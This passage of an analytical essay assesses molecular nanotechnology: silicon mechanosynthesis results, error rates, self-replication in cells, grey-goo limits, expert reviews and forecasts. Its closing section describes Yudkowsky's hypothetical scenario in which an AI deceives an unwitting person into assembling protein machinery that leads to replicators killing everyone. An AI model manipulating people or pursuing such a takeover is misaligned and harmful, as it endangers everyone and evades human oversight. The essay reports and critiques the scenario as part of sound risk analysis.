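| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the target instead of delivering its carbon. Another 11 attempts gave results that never recurred and that the group couldn't explain. One wrong product recurred, but only in the last step, where a finished chain stood next to the target. Cowie and colleagues suggest that either the tool or the growing chain may have bonded to the finished chain. The lower yield in that step could still be chance, since there were only 32 attempts. But one would expect this kind of problem as a structure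 fills up, because each new piece is something else the next tool can react with.

The same tool worked much less well on bare silicon, which has no hydrogen on its surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report that it delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, and that the carbon ended up in more than one arrangement. In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface, and a redesigned tool did this every time. Careful preparation of the site therefore seems to account for much of the 93 percent. A real machine would have to prepare every site as it worked, including sites on top of things it had just built.

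The evidence identifying these structures is good but indirect, because an STM image does not identify elements or show bonds directly. Cowie and colleagues compared their images with simulated ones, ruled out known defects and other arrangements, and checked that the tool's image had changed as it should after a carbon transfer. The carbon pairs also match structures that researchers had previously made by breaking down simple gases on silicon. The four-carbon chain is less certain because nobody had reported it before, and its simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute this difference to the microscope's resolution, which is plausible.

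### How errors add up

If the failures are independent, all four steps in the table succeed about 70 percent of the time. That is not bad for a structure of eight carbon atoms, but it excludes any errors in making the dangling bonds, and the success rate falls sharply as steps are added. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 48 percent of the time, and a hundred about 0.07 percent. To have even odds of completing a million steps without repairs, a machine would need an error rate of about 7 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times lower than the 7 in 100 assumed here.

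These experiments are also too small to show anything close to that reliability. Even the redesigned tool's 163 successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

In inverted-mode STM, the operator takes an image after every step and so knows at once when something has gone wrong. If every failure could be detected and undone, a million steps with a 7 percent error rate would take only about 1.08 million attempts, plus the repairs.

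Success then depends on the share of failures that nobody can repair. If an operator could undo 99 of every 100 failures, the chance of completing a hundred steps would rise from 0.07 percent to about 93 percent, but ten thousand steps would still succeed only about once in 2,000 tries. For even odds of completing a million steps, no more than about one failure in 100,000 could be beyond repair.

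CBN's researchers have begun repairing such errors. Blue and colleagues report that when a silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, they picked it up with another tool. If a tool removes a hydrogen atom by accident, the operator has to replace it, which Taleana Huff and colleagues had already done mechanically with an atomic force microscope in 2017, before she joined the company's work. Removing a carbon chain that has bonded in the wrong place looks harder, because pulling on it may tear out the silicon underneath. If a tool breaks and strips a large area, as one did in the hydrogen experiment, the operator probably has to start again. A few accidents like that in every thousand steps would rule out large structures, however well the operator repaired everything else.

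Drexler's factories also could not pause for imaging after each of a million operations a second. They would need either much more reliable reactions or a much faster test, such as checking by contact whether a tool still carries its load.

### Smalley's objections in the laboratory

Smalley argued that a machine would need a separate finger for each atom around a reaction. In these experiments, as Drexler had predicted, one molecule approaches from one side and a crystal from the other, and ordinary bonds hold the surrounding atoms in place.

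Smalley's other early objection was that the fingers would stick to what they carried. On prepared silicon, the tool released its carbon in more than 90 percent of attempts. On bare silicon, it often came away with an extra atom instead. Atoms do stick to tools, then, but which ones stick depends largely on the tool and surface chosen. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these systems. The article comes from an outlet that promotes cryonics and wants molecular repair to be possible, but its conclusion seems right.

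The experiments also took place in an ultra-high vacuum, without water, and produced a carbon structure that nobody had reported making by other means. This is strong evidence against Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs enzymes, or something like them, in water.

Smalley's argument about reaction coordinates holds up better. He had said that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction unless a fairly large group of atoms guided them. CBN's operators moved the probe along a single straight line during each reaction, and the forces between the atoms completed it. But they needed a rigid fifty-atom molecule to hold the carbon and a carefully prepared site to receive it, and without the prepared site, the results were a mixture. One could call this arrangement "something very much like an enzyme". But then chemists can meet Smalley's condition with a dry, rigid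 molecule, and it no longer counts against Drexler's machines.

Smalley predicted that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, and that is still true of the reactions demonstrated so far. CBN's researchers have reported four kinds that mostly work as the operator intends: taking a hydrogen atom off silicon, bonding a carbon pair to silicon, bonding a second carbon pair to the first, and pulling out a silicon atom. Older work adds a few more, such as refilling a hole with silicon and putting hydrogen back. Freitas and Merkle's scheme for making diamond needs 65 reaction sequences, many with several steps.

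It is harder to say whether it will stay accurate. Four successes would be encouraging if CBN's chemists had tried five reactions, but much less so if they had tried four hundred. A company that files patents has little reason to publish its failures, so the reported reactions probably make the chemistry look more reliable than it is. The four reactions do fit together, since removing hydrogen prepares a site for carbon and the first carbon pair provides a site for the next. But they are not yet enough to build even a simple solid part. The longest chain has four carbon atoms, and nobody has branched a chain, closed one into a ring or started a second layer.

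### Cold, slow and on silicon

Low temperature holds the atoms still in these experiments, but it also suppresses side reactions that could occur in warmer conditions. By the rough formula, a tool that could rearrange itself over a barrier of 0.3 eV would essentially never do so at 4 K, but would do so nearly 100 million times a second at room temperature. We can therefore infer very little about the yield in a warm factory from a yield of 93 percent at 4 K. The silicon-removing tool worked equally well at 77 K, which is encouraging, but CBN has published no carbon-placing yields at that temperature. A cold factory is possible in principle, though it would cost a lot more to run than the one Drexler described.

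The need for a vacuum is less of a problem than the choice of silicon, because Drexler's later designs also assumed a vacuum. Heating silicon for five minutes gave the researchers a flat, clean, conducting surface, but there is no similarly quick way to get one on diamond. The carbon they placed forms short chains lying across the silicon, not the rigid lattice that Drexler's parts require. Moriarty's original question, whether Freitas and Merkle's tools work on diamond, is therefore still unanswered.

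Each tool also works only once. Chemists make the molecules in flasks, and the researchers scatter them on a surface. A tool weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so placing a gram of carbon would use up at least 20 grams of tools. Freitas and Merkle calculated reactions for recharging used tools, but the preprints do not demonstrate any, so the apparatus still depends entirely on ordinary chemistry for its supplies.

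It is also slow, because one probe reacts with one molecule at a time. Even at one transfer a minute, nonstop, a million transfers would take nearly two years. Software could take over much of the operator's work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. This would reduce the labour and perhaps the aiming errors, but a factory also needs huge numbers of probes working in parallel, and the present probes are attached to laboratory microscopes cooled with liquid helium. Nothing built this way so far has a moving part or can place an atom itself.

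The results also come from a single company with money at stake. Blue and colleagues declare that the company has filed patents and wants to commercialise the method. They keep the underlying data private as intellectual property, although academics can ask to see more of it. Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer reviewed. The same month, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), an abstract for a talk at a Canadian physics congress, described the hydrogen paper as submitted for review.

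None of this is a reason to think the results are wrong. The papers report failures as well as successes, and the seven misses appear in the supplement to the hydrogen paper. Biostasis lists independent replication as still to come, and the hydrogen result would be a sensible place to begin. Barrera and colleagues describe how to make the probe and deposit the tool molecules, and they cite a patent for the synthesis, so another laboratory with a low-temperature STM would have published methods to work from.

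## What living cells show about self-replicating machines

CBN's microscopes use up a tool for every pair of carbon atoms they place, and chemists have to make each replacement. A bacterium makes all its own tools, and a copy of itself, from little more than sugar, salts and water. Cells are therefore the best evidence we have about self-replicating machines, but it is hard to tell how much of it applies to machines made of other materials.

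### How a ribosome places its parts

A ribosome is a lump of RNA and protein about 20 nm across. A strand of messenger RNA runs through it and specifies each amino acid with three chemical letters. Small carrier molecules called transfer RNAs each bring in one amino acid, and a carrier stays only if its own three letters pair with the three messenger RNA letters in position. The ribosome then holds two carriers side by side, one with the unfinished protein chain and one with the next amino acid. The chain bonds to the new amino acid, the ribosome moves along three letters, and the empty carrier leaves. In bacteria this cycle repeats up to about 20 times a second.

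In 2004 Sievers and colleagues compared this reaction with a similar one between molecules floating freely. The ribosome made it about 20 million times faster, almost entirely by holding the reactants in the right arrangement. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that much of chemistry can be done by positioning molecules. But the ribosome controls position only over the last nanometre or so, and relies on random motion to bring the reactants within that range.

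The ribosome also makes mistakes. It checks each carrier twice, and uses chemical fuel between the checks to make the second independent of the first. If each check let through one wrong carrier in 100, both would let through one in 10,000. Measured error rates are between about one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, so about 3 to 26 percent of proteins 300 amino acids long contain at least one error.

Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate only one error in 100 million operations. Cells get by with parts at least 10,000 times less reliable because they make many copies of most proteins, a single wrong amino acid often does little harm, and enzymes break down many faulty copies. A rigid machine with one copy of each gear would have none of these protections.

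### How a bacterium copies itself

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on glucose, ammonium and a few mineral salts. Its enzymes break down the glucose for energy and turn some of it into amino acids, fats and the building blocks of DNA. Its ribosomes make more enzymes and the protein for more ribosomes, while other enzymes copy the DNA. The cell grows and then divides in two.

Cells copy their instructions much more accurately than they make their parts. After proofreading and repair, *E. coli* makes about one error per five billion DNA letters. Its genome has 4.6 million letters, so only about one copy in a thousand contains a new mistake.

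Freitas (2000) reports in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* that the fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes in a rich broth and about an hour on glucose and salts. It could not go much faster, because a ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids. A ribosome links 20 amino acids a second, so it needs more than six minutes just to make the protein for another ribosome.

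A machine does not have to be very complicated to copy itself. In 2016 Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut a bacterium down to 473 genes, and it still copied itself about every three hours. It depended on a broth that supplied most of its building blocks, so they had made it simpler partly by making it less self-sufficient. They did not know what 149 of the genes did.

Living cells show that molecular machines can replicate from materials around them, at room temperature, within the known laws of physics. Smalley's article called "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots" impossible, a claim that depends on the word "mechanical". As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* pointed out, his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections applied to mechanosynthesis, not to replication.

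Cells are weak evidence that a dry, rigid, diamond-like machine could replicate. Water carries a cell's parts around and lets two halves of a membrane flow apart. Such a machine would need a different mechanism for each job, and no organism has either mechanism.

### Nineteen million years or ten hours

Smalley asked how long a single assembler would take to make a useful amount of anything. He supposed that it placed a billion atoms a second and had to place a mole of them, the chemist's standard count of about 6 × 10²³, which in carbon weighs 12 grams:

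6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 19 million years.

Drexler's calculation in *Engines of Creation* starts with a replicator of about a billion atoms that handles a million of them a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, 36 doublings take ten hours and produce

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion replicators.

These results are consistent because Smalley's applies to a single machine that never copies itself. Smalley also calculated that a billion-atom machine working at his faster rate would copy itself in a second. After a minute there would be 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) machines, which together could place a mole of atoms in about half a millisecond. Drexler and Smalley therefore agreed that a lone assembler would be useless and that replicating ones would be extremely powerful, but they disagreed about whether such machines could exist.

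Drexler's 69 billion replicators would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. If they kept doubling, they would reach a tonne about 18 hours from the start and outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The descendants of a single bacterium that divided every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria never come close, mostly because they run out of food. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that replicators would eventually wear out, get damaged or turn to other work. Knowing a population's doubling time therefore helps very little in predicting how large it will grow, unless one also knows what it lives on.

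### Grey goo and its limits

Drexler had warned in *Engines* that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas tried to work out whether this was possible. He estimated that the smallest self-sufficient replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours if nothing else slowed them down.

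His replicator is probably too small. It weighs about a twentieth as much as the 473-gene bacterium, whose DNA alone contains about 35 million atoms. The replicator would also have to digest every kind of living thing, instead of the prepared broth the bacterium lives on.

Living matter is the obvious food for self-replicating machines because it supplies both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock contains about a thousandth as much carbon by weight and hardly any usable energy. But living matter is short of some elements that Drexler's designs use, and a shortage of sulphur alone might make copying up to 41 times slower.

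The replicators would also need time to spread. At typical wind speeds, they would take about a month to cover the Earth from one place, or about 40 minutes if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore gives some protection against an accident but almost none against a well-prepared attacker.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, which was Drexler's estimate for processes not designed to save energy. There are about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, so converting all of it into replicators would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the conversion took 20 months, it would add about 6 percent to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun and warm the surface by about 4 °C. If it took three days, the same formula gives a surface temperature of about 250 °C, hot enough to set wood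 on fire. The last doubling alone would have to take about two weeks to avoid boiling the water in the living matter being converted.

So Drexler's "matter of days" looks too short. But heat would only slow the replicators, and only late in their growth. If they kept the average temperature below 27 °C, they could grow at full speed until they weighed about 50 million tonnes. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months. Freitas hoped that people would notice the warming and respond in time.

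The limit depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might reduce it a thousandfold, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything, but nobody has a design that efficient. Peter McCluskey, replying to a post by Finney, also questioned whether heat would constrain the replicators as Freitas assumed.

Freitas's defence assumed very advanced technology, including about 10²¹ tiny monitors that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. In May 2000 Yudkowsky endorsed Finney's complaint that these defenders were far more sophisticated than the attackers, which could not match the efficiency of green plants. The complaint seems right. If replicators came first, the defences might not exist yet.

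A weapon would not need to consume the biosphere either. Freitas modelled replicators drilling through human tissue, and his formula implies that about a thousand tonnes of them could kill everyone in a day. That is far less than the 50 million tonnes at which heat starts to matter.

In Freitas's fastest scenario, "grey dust" would float in the air, take its carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. He calculated that it could block out the Sun in about two days, going from 1 percent dimming to darkness in only three and a half hours. To grow this way, the dust would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Finney doubted that this was possible, since most large designs also used heavier elements. Of the three designs that Freitas checked, one consisted of 91 percent those four elements, but the others only 37 and 30 percent.

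### Could a replicator be much better than a cell?

In 2023 the chemistry blogger bhauth argued that no microscopic replicator is likely to be radically better than a cell. He or she considers more than a dozen supposed advantages of artificial machines, and claims that each is impossible, useless or already present in living things.

Some of the points concern materials. Iron is common, yet a lack of it often limits the growth of algae, so a mostly metal replicator would have trouble getting enough. Bare metal also oxidises in air or water, which makes it hard to add one atom at a time. One commenter replied that a machine could assemble the metal in an oxygen-free compartment and coat it afterwards, but bhauth answered that some oxygen would leak in whenever materials passed through the wall. This is a reasonable objection to metal replicators, but Drexler's designs are mostly carbon and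 silicon.

Leaks matter more for a machine with a vacuum inside. Pumping out the gas seems to need little energy, though bhauth thought it would take too much for the machine to compete with ordinary life, and might be impossible. Emptying a cube 100 nm wide against atmospheric pressure takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about what a cell gets from 1,200 molecules of its fuel, ATP. A bacterium uses billions of ATP molecules each time it divides. Keeping out every stray molecule, the problem Jones raised, looks much harder.

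bhauth also argued that, without liquid inside, small parts would clump together. That would be a serious problem for loose parts. A commenter suggested fixing the parts to the walls, as Drexler's factories do, and bhauth replied that their moving arms would then stick to the walls. Stiff arms held well apart could probably avoid this.

The most important objection is that enzymes need to be flexible. They change shape to grip their targets and to make one reaction drive another. bhauth concluded that controlled chemistry needs floppy molecules, and that mounting them on rigid arms is pointless. A replicator would therefore still need enzymes and ribosomes, and its arms would be useful only for building more arms.

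The commenter Thomas Kwa asked why this would rule out the simulated tools for building diamond, which do not resemble enzymes. The later experiments on silicon strengthen his question, because CBN's tool has a rigid cage and still transfers carbon to a chosen site. bhauth answered that such tools need a high vacuum and very reactive ingredients, and that nothing like an enzyme could plausibly make those ingredients. Nobody has shown that a tiny rigid machine could supply itself with tools.

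bhauth asked, too, how a replicator with a diamond shell could ever divide, since there is no way to remove carbon from diamond at low temperatures. It might not have to divide. A factory can make another factory without splitting in half, though it does need a door.

Many of these points rest on the claim that evolution has already found nearly every useful mechanism that works at ordinary temperatures. Commenters pointed out that evolution cannot easily redesign a basic system once everything else depends on it, and that scientists have made working cells with extra letters in their DNA. These cells are a good example of something evolution missed, but they do not replicate better than natural cells.

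Another commenter objected that the conclusion fails if just one or two of the points are wrong. Ten independent points that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all being true. But these points are not independent, because most of them are probably right if evolution has searched thoroughly, and several could be wrong together if it has not.

bhauth makes a good case that a dry replicator would have trouble outcompeting bacteria in soil or seawater. The case is much weaker against dry machines that do things bacteria cannot, such as making fast computers. As one reader suggested, a designer could also combine the two, using modified cells for replication and dry machinery to make the products.

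### Factories that cannot run wild

A nanofactory avoids many of these problems because it does not have to operate in the wild. It can receive purified ingredients, power and instructions from outside, so it can make the parts for a second factory without being able to forage, digest or move around. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which Drexler and Chris Phoenix published in June 2004, set out Drexler's case for doing without free-living replicators.

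An accident would then be unlikely to produce grey goo. A broken nanofactory would not start consuming leaves, just as a broken lathe would not start digging for iron ore. Freitas had also thought that building omnivorous replicators would take long, deliberate effort.

But this argument is about what manufacturers would want. Someone building a weapon might want the abilities that manufacturers leave out, and a nanofactory would be an excellent tool for trying to add them. They would still have to solve the problems of leaks, fuel and digestion. Bacteria show that solutions can fit in a space a thousandth of a millimetre wide, at least when the machinery is soft and wet.

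### Artificial machines in solution

Chemists have built much simpler machines that work roughly like ribosomes. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported one that joins amino acids into a short chain, or peptide. It is a ring-shaped molecule threaded onto a rod that carries three amino acids. The ring moves randomly along the rod until an amino acid blocks its way. A sulphur-bearing arm on the ring picks up that amino acid and adds it to a growing chain, which clears the path to the next one. After adding the third, the ring slips off the end of the rod with the finished peptide.

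The machine takes about 12 hours to make each bond, which is nearly a million times slower than a ribosome. About 10¹⁸ of them working at once made a few milligrams of product. Each machine works only once. Chemists also have to put the amino acids on the rod in the right order beforehand, so the machine copies a sequence they have already built. In 2017 the group reported a machine whose arm moves a molecule between two sites, so the chemists could choose which of four products to make.

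Others have started from biological materials. In 2025 Lauko and colleagues at the University of Washington reported enzymes, designed from scratch by computer, that break a common type of chemical bond in several steps. Drexler's 1981 route began with designing proteins, and this work goes well beyond designing proteins that only fold. Also in 2025, researchers at the University of Stuttgart deformed artificial cell membranes and opened channels in them using folded sheets of DNA that change shape on command, but none of these devices makes its own parts.

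Drexler expected soft machines like these to lead to hard ones, but so far they have mostly led to better soft machines. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who read *Engines* with enthusiasm around 1990, wrote in July 2026 that molecular technology "has very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He did not blame this on researchers being stupid or conventional, and noted that even people Drexler inspired had moved to wetter and messier projects. This is some evidence that the soft route is easier, but weaker evidence that the hard one is impossible, because people working with proteins and DNA had medical research budgets and could copy parts that already worked.

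## What expert reviews and forecasts concluded

Research on hard machines never had budgets like those, and funders who asked experts for advice got little encouragement. Between 2004 and 2015, four groups published reviews that covered Drexler's proposals. Only the first review came close to calling his machines impossible, and it relied heavily on Smalley.

### The British academies

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, whose members included scientists, a philosopher and an environmentalist. That November, the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at the study's workshop thought self-replicating "nanorobots" were probably physically impossible.

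The final report came out in July 2004 and was mostly about other kinds of nanotechnology. In a later review, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Open Philanthropy found only two pages in it on ideas like Drexler's. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who questioned whether an assembler could manage the energy its reactions would absorb and release.

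The academies wrote that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. That was true only of complete machines, since journals had already published Drexler's 1981 paper and Walch and Merkle's calculations for a single reaction. An annex repeated Smalley's objections about fingers and added that atoms in the surrounding gas or liquid would knock an assembler about too much for accurate work, though Drexler's later designs were meant to operate in a vacuum.

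The annex said that most scientists believed a mechanical self-replicating robot was impossible, but it concluded only that making one was "well beyond the current state of knowledge", which hardly anyone disputed. The report also wrongly said that Drexler had "retracted his position" on grey goo. He still thought physical law allowed runaway replicators.

### How Congress changed the question

A US bill on nanotechnology originally called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. Late in the process, Congress changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly". The New Atlantis reported in a 2004 commentary sympathetic to Drexler that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

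The new wording made the question almost trivial, because manufacturers already used self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. The bill became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the date on the magazine issue that carried the Drexler–Smalley exchange. Congress also ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices", but did not ask whether anyone could build them.

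Both studies went to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee concluded fairly quickly that self-assembly can make materials and simple devices, then chose to consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision. The lobbying had changed the law, but the committee still discussed Drexler's work for about four pages.

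### "Cannot be reliably predicted"

Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the committee expected its yield to become negligible for sufficiently complex products. Manufacturing such products would require more than simple self-assembly, and Drexler had proposed one approach. The committee found his proposals hard to evaluate because experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It accepted that his arguments used established science and identified no specific error in *Nanosystems*.

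The committee compared this kind of work to Tsiolkovsky's analysis of rockets, the precedent Drexler usually cites, and to current studies of space elevators. Rockets have since been built but space elevators have not, so the comparison was neutral about whether the technology would be built.

The National Research Council's main finding was that engineers could calculate values for these systems' range of reactions, error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency, but that the values people would eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found that the best research path could not be reliably predicted either. This was a reasonable judgment in 2006, at least for reactions and error rates, since Drexler had mostly estimated the energy barriers behind them.

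The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It wanted scientists to identify the basic experimental steps most important to the long-term goal, and to attempt proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. It did not name a reaction to try first or suggest a budget.

Funders paid for some experiments of this kind, but not for a sustained programme. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the committee was reviewing, coordinates federal agencies and does not itself fund research. Drexler told GiveWell that the recommendation disappeared from the report's executive summary and got little attention. He also said there had been pressure to prevent the study, and then to make its conclusion negative, though he was not a neutral witness.

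The 2015 US budget included more than $1.5 billion for the initiative, but GiveWell found no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing. The closest things to what the committee had recommended were Britain's grant for Moriarty's experiments, Canada's support for CBN, and a 2008 US defence research contract for a group led by the Texas company Zyvex. Zyvex used an STM to strip hydrogen from silicon in patterns that determine where new atoms attach.

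### A roadmap without dates

The Foresight Institute launched a project in 2005 with Battelle, a non-profit that manages several US national laboratories. The project aimed to work out how to get from existing laboratory methods to atomically precise manufacturing. More than 70 people took part over three years, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Roadmap officially released* (2008). The result was Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007).

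The roadmap's steering committee included eminent chemists such as Paul Alivisatos, Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart. But Drexler helped to lead and edit the project, and Nanorex, the company he was then working for, helped to pay for it. The roadmap also largely assumed that its goal was feasible, so we can't infer that all 70 expert participants, including Jones, who took part in the workshops, believed nanofactories were possible.

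The roadmap has three stages, none of which has a date. The first uses ribosomes, DNA structures and scanning probes, and the second uses artificial molecular machines in solvents. In the third, machines work without a solvent and make products such as "exaflop laptop computers", which would perform a billion billion operations a second.

The roadmap's experimental advice was more specific than the National Research Council's. It recommended microscope tips with a known, repeatable arrangement of atoms, tools that could detect when they had picked up or released a load, and positioning accurate to better than 0.1 nm. These were sensible responses to problems like those Moriarty had raised, and CBN later got around the tip problem by using inverted-mode STM.

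The roadmap did give a timeframe for one prediction, that Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) would require greater atomic precision "probably in the next 15 years or less". Fifteen years later, chipmakers were still adding transistors, mainly through better lithography and new transistor shapes. Drexler told GiveWell that the roadmap had little visible impact, perhaps because it lacked the right sponsors and some key participants, and because its recommendations were too diffuse.

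### Open Philanthropy's five interviews

Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published its review in June 2015. It called the review a "shallow overview" and did not try to judge the technical arguments. Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, disclosed that he had once worked with Drexler at Oxford.

The review drew mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. They generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Moriarty still doubted that it would work for most materials. Jones still doubted Drexler's route from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. The review concluded that there was no scientific consensus on feasibility.

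The interviewees agreed more about warning signs. They thought dangerous capabilities would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed them in secret. Phoenix thought a secret project might take as little as ten years. Marblestone expected gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time to reveal such a project. CBN's years of little-noticed work suggest some caution about these expectations.

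### Forecasts against outcomes

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technological forecasts, predicted "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s" in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003). He based his dates partly on how fast components were shrinking. The table compares his prediction with others that included dates.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
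|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Assemblers in 10 to 50 years | None yet; ends in 2036 |
| Drexler | 1992 | Large-scale applications in 15 years "would not be surprising" | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil | 2003 | Molecular assembly in the 2020s | None yet; ends in 2029 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | By 2004 | A fabricator is plausible within a decade | Did not happen |
| Jones | 2004 | A fabricator within a decade is highly implausible | Correct |
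| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | First assembler or nanofactory perhaps in 2015–2019 | Did not happen |
| Drexler | 2014 | Hard to rule out within ten years of starting a well-funded programme | Untested |
| Marblestone | 2014 | Serious risks extremely unlikely within ten years | Correct |
| Moriarty | 2014 | Small 3D objects built atom by atom in about 30 years, if all goes well | Open until about 2044 |

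Kurzweil's prediction has three years left, but it looks very likely to fail. He expected the size of components to shrink about fourfold per decade, which would bring most electronic and many mechanical technologies below 100 nm by the 2020s. The National Research Council found that if chipmakers kept shrinking their smallest features at the same rate, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. Kurzweil's date was much earlier partly because he chose a much easier threshold. A diamond cube 100 nm wide contains about 180 million atoms, and someone who can carve the cube may still be unable to place individual atoms.

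The Feynman Grand Prize is a stricter test. Since the 1990s the Foresight Institute has offered $250,000 to whoever first builds both a robotic arm that fits inside a 100 nm cube and a simple computing device that fits inside a 50 nm cube. The arm must position things to within 0.1 nm. Nobody has won the prize. In 2018 a group in Munich made a 25 nm arm out of DNA and steered it with electric fields, but DNA is much too floppy to meet the 0.1 nm requirement.

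Proponents have therefore predicted dates poorly. Sceptics have predicted them better, but deserve only modest credit, because an unfunded technology usually does not arrive within ten years. They have been less accurate about chemistry. Smalley and the British academies treated fat and sticky fingers as basic obstacles to assembly, and the silicon experiments of 2025 and 2026 showed that they were not. Moriarty had already dropped this kind of objection. In a 2011 interview quoted by GiveWell, he said that single-atom chemistry driven purely by mechanical force was "demonstrably valid".

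All the forecasts in the table predate the new silicon results, which are most relevant to Moriarty's. If CBN's researchers can soon build a second layer on top of their carbon chains, 2044 will look too late for small objects. That result would still be weak evidence about when anyone will build a factory.

### What a few experts can show

Few physicists had read *Nanosystems*, and Physics World reported that many scientists dismissed Drexler's tiny robots as self-evidently absurd. A poll of scientists would therefore mostly have measured their first impressions. The British academies wrote in 2004 that most scientists thought the self-replicating robot impossible, while the National Research Council wrote in 2006 that most nanoscale scientists thought it too early to predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do. The two statements were about somewhat different machines, but neither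 cited a survey.

The reviews are also less independent than they seem. Drexler wrote the main analysis that the National Research Council considered, helped lead the roadmap, and was one of Open Philanthropy's five interviewees. Jones took part in both the roadmap and the interviews. Specialists' opinions are most useful on problems they have worked on. Moriarty could draw on experience when judging whether a microscope tip would stay sharp, but nobody had comparable experience of a complete nanofactory.

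A review that finds no proof that something is feasible may be very weak evidence that it is impossible. Suppose someone thought in 2006 that assemblers had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. So few people had worked on them that, even if they were feasible, there was perhaps a 95 percent chance that nobody would have demonstrated one yet. The lack of a demonstration should therefore lower the estimate only to about 49 percent. Nobody has carried out a large, well-run programme to develop assemblers, but if one had an 80 percent chance of succeeding with a feasible design, its failure should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

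## How much experimentation an AI would need

The forecasts above were about human researchers. Some people who worry about AI expect nanomachines much sooner, because they think a sufficiently intelligent system could work out nearly everything by reasoning, with few experiments. Their critics think anyone who skips the experiments will get the chemistry wrong.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known version in *AGI Ruin* (2022). In his scenario, an AI with internet access pays commercial laboratories to make proteins it has designed, and persuades an unwitting person to combine them. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds more advanced machinery. That machinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

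Yudkowsky meant this as a lower bound, since a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might think of something better. His route resembles the one Drexler proposed in 1981 and has the same gap, because nobody has used protein machines to build tougher ones. The computational physicist who writes as titotal raised this problem in the 2023 investigation *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Tools that stick to each other will still stick when a protein machine holds them, and a wobbly protein arm seems a worse mount for them than a computer-controlled microscope.

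titotal found no scientific paper that used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", and traced it to a tweet that Yudkowsky wrote in September 2021. In November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under the essay that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria. He said the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond by mechanosynthesis.

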